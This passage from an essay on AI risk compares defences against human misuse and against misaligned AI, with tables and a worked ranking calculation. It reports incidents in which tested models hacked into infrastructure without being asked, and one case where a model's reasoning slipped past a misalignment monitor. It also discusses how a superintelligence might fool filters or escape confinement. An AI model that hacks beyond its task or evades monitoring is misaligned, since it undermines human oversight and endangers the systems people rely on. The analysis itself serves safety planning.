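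| Defence | Against a malicious person | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Stops thieves from copying the model | Makes it harder for the model to get itself copied |
| Monitoring | Finds people who ask for dangerous help | Finds agents that go beyond their task |
| Restricting access | Limits who can use a dangerous model | Limits which systems an agent can reach |
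| Fixing flaws in other people's software | Leaves fewer ways in | Leaves fewer ways in |
| Vetting users and banning accounts | Removes known offenders | Little help |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Helps, unless someone removes the training | Little help if nobody made the request |
| Better supervision of what the model learns to aim at | Little help, and may produce a more useful tool | The main defence |

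Anthropic's investigation gives some evidence that defences against one risk can help with the other. When its researchers tested their safeguards against the three main incidents, they found that the misuse filters, which stop people from using Claude Fable 5 for hacking, would have blocked all three. A newer monitor for misalignment, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the worst incident, the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real.

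The testers had switched off those filters to find out how much the models could help a hacker. This also removed a protection against models that hack without being asked. OpenAI had also left out many of its usual safeguards. It later found that ChatGPT's normal settings and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold.

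The companies reported these results themselves, after the fact, and the models involved were not trying very hard to escape notice. Control-first writers could reply that filters catch only recognisable hacking. A superintelligence might invent an attack that no filter would detect, or mislead the filter as Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor. On this view, shared defences are valuable against existing agents but may be worthless against a superintelligence, the case where control matters most.

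### What this does to a ranking

Shared defences change how the ranking is calculated. Let *a* again be the chance that somebody can control the first superintelligence, and *m* the chance that people then use it catastrophically. Ignoring earlier disasters, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is a(1 − m). Suppose *m* is 0.2 and three defences cost the same. One raises *a* by a percentage point, another lowers *m* by a point, and a shared defence does both.

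| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Better control only | +0.80 points | +0.80 points |
| Less misuse only | +0.10 points | +0.90 points |
| Shared defence | +0.91 points | +1.71 points |

The shared defence is the best value in both columns, so even people who disagree completely about which risk is worse could agree to fund it. Which risk they rank higher matters only when they have to choose between defences that each address only one risk, or when the shared defence is much weaker or more expensive. If a filter has no effect on a superintelligence, it adds nothing to *a*, and someone who thinks control is unlikely should go back to research on control.

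Early AI safety research mostly addressed only one of the two risks. MIRI's researchers were working on how to give a superintelligence the right goals, which would do little to stop a thief or dictator who controlled one. It therefore mattered to their work whether misuse or misalignment ranked higher. The ranking would have mattered less to someone designing secure computers for AI research, since those could keep intruders out as well as keep a model in. This is close to Yampolskiy's view that a safety mechanism has to withstand malicious people.

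The early writers considered confining an AI, but they doubted it would be enough, partly because confinement makes an AI less useful. AISI left its agents connected to the internet in 2026 for a similar reason, since they needed to download tools and human attackers have internet access too. AISI now requires a specific justification before giving an agent that access.
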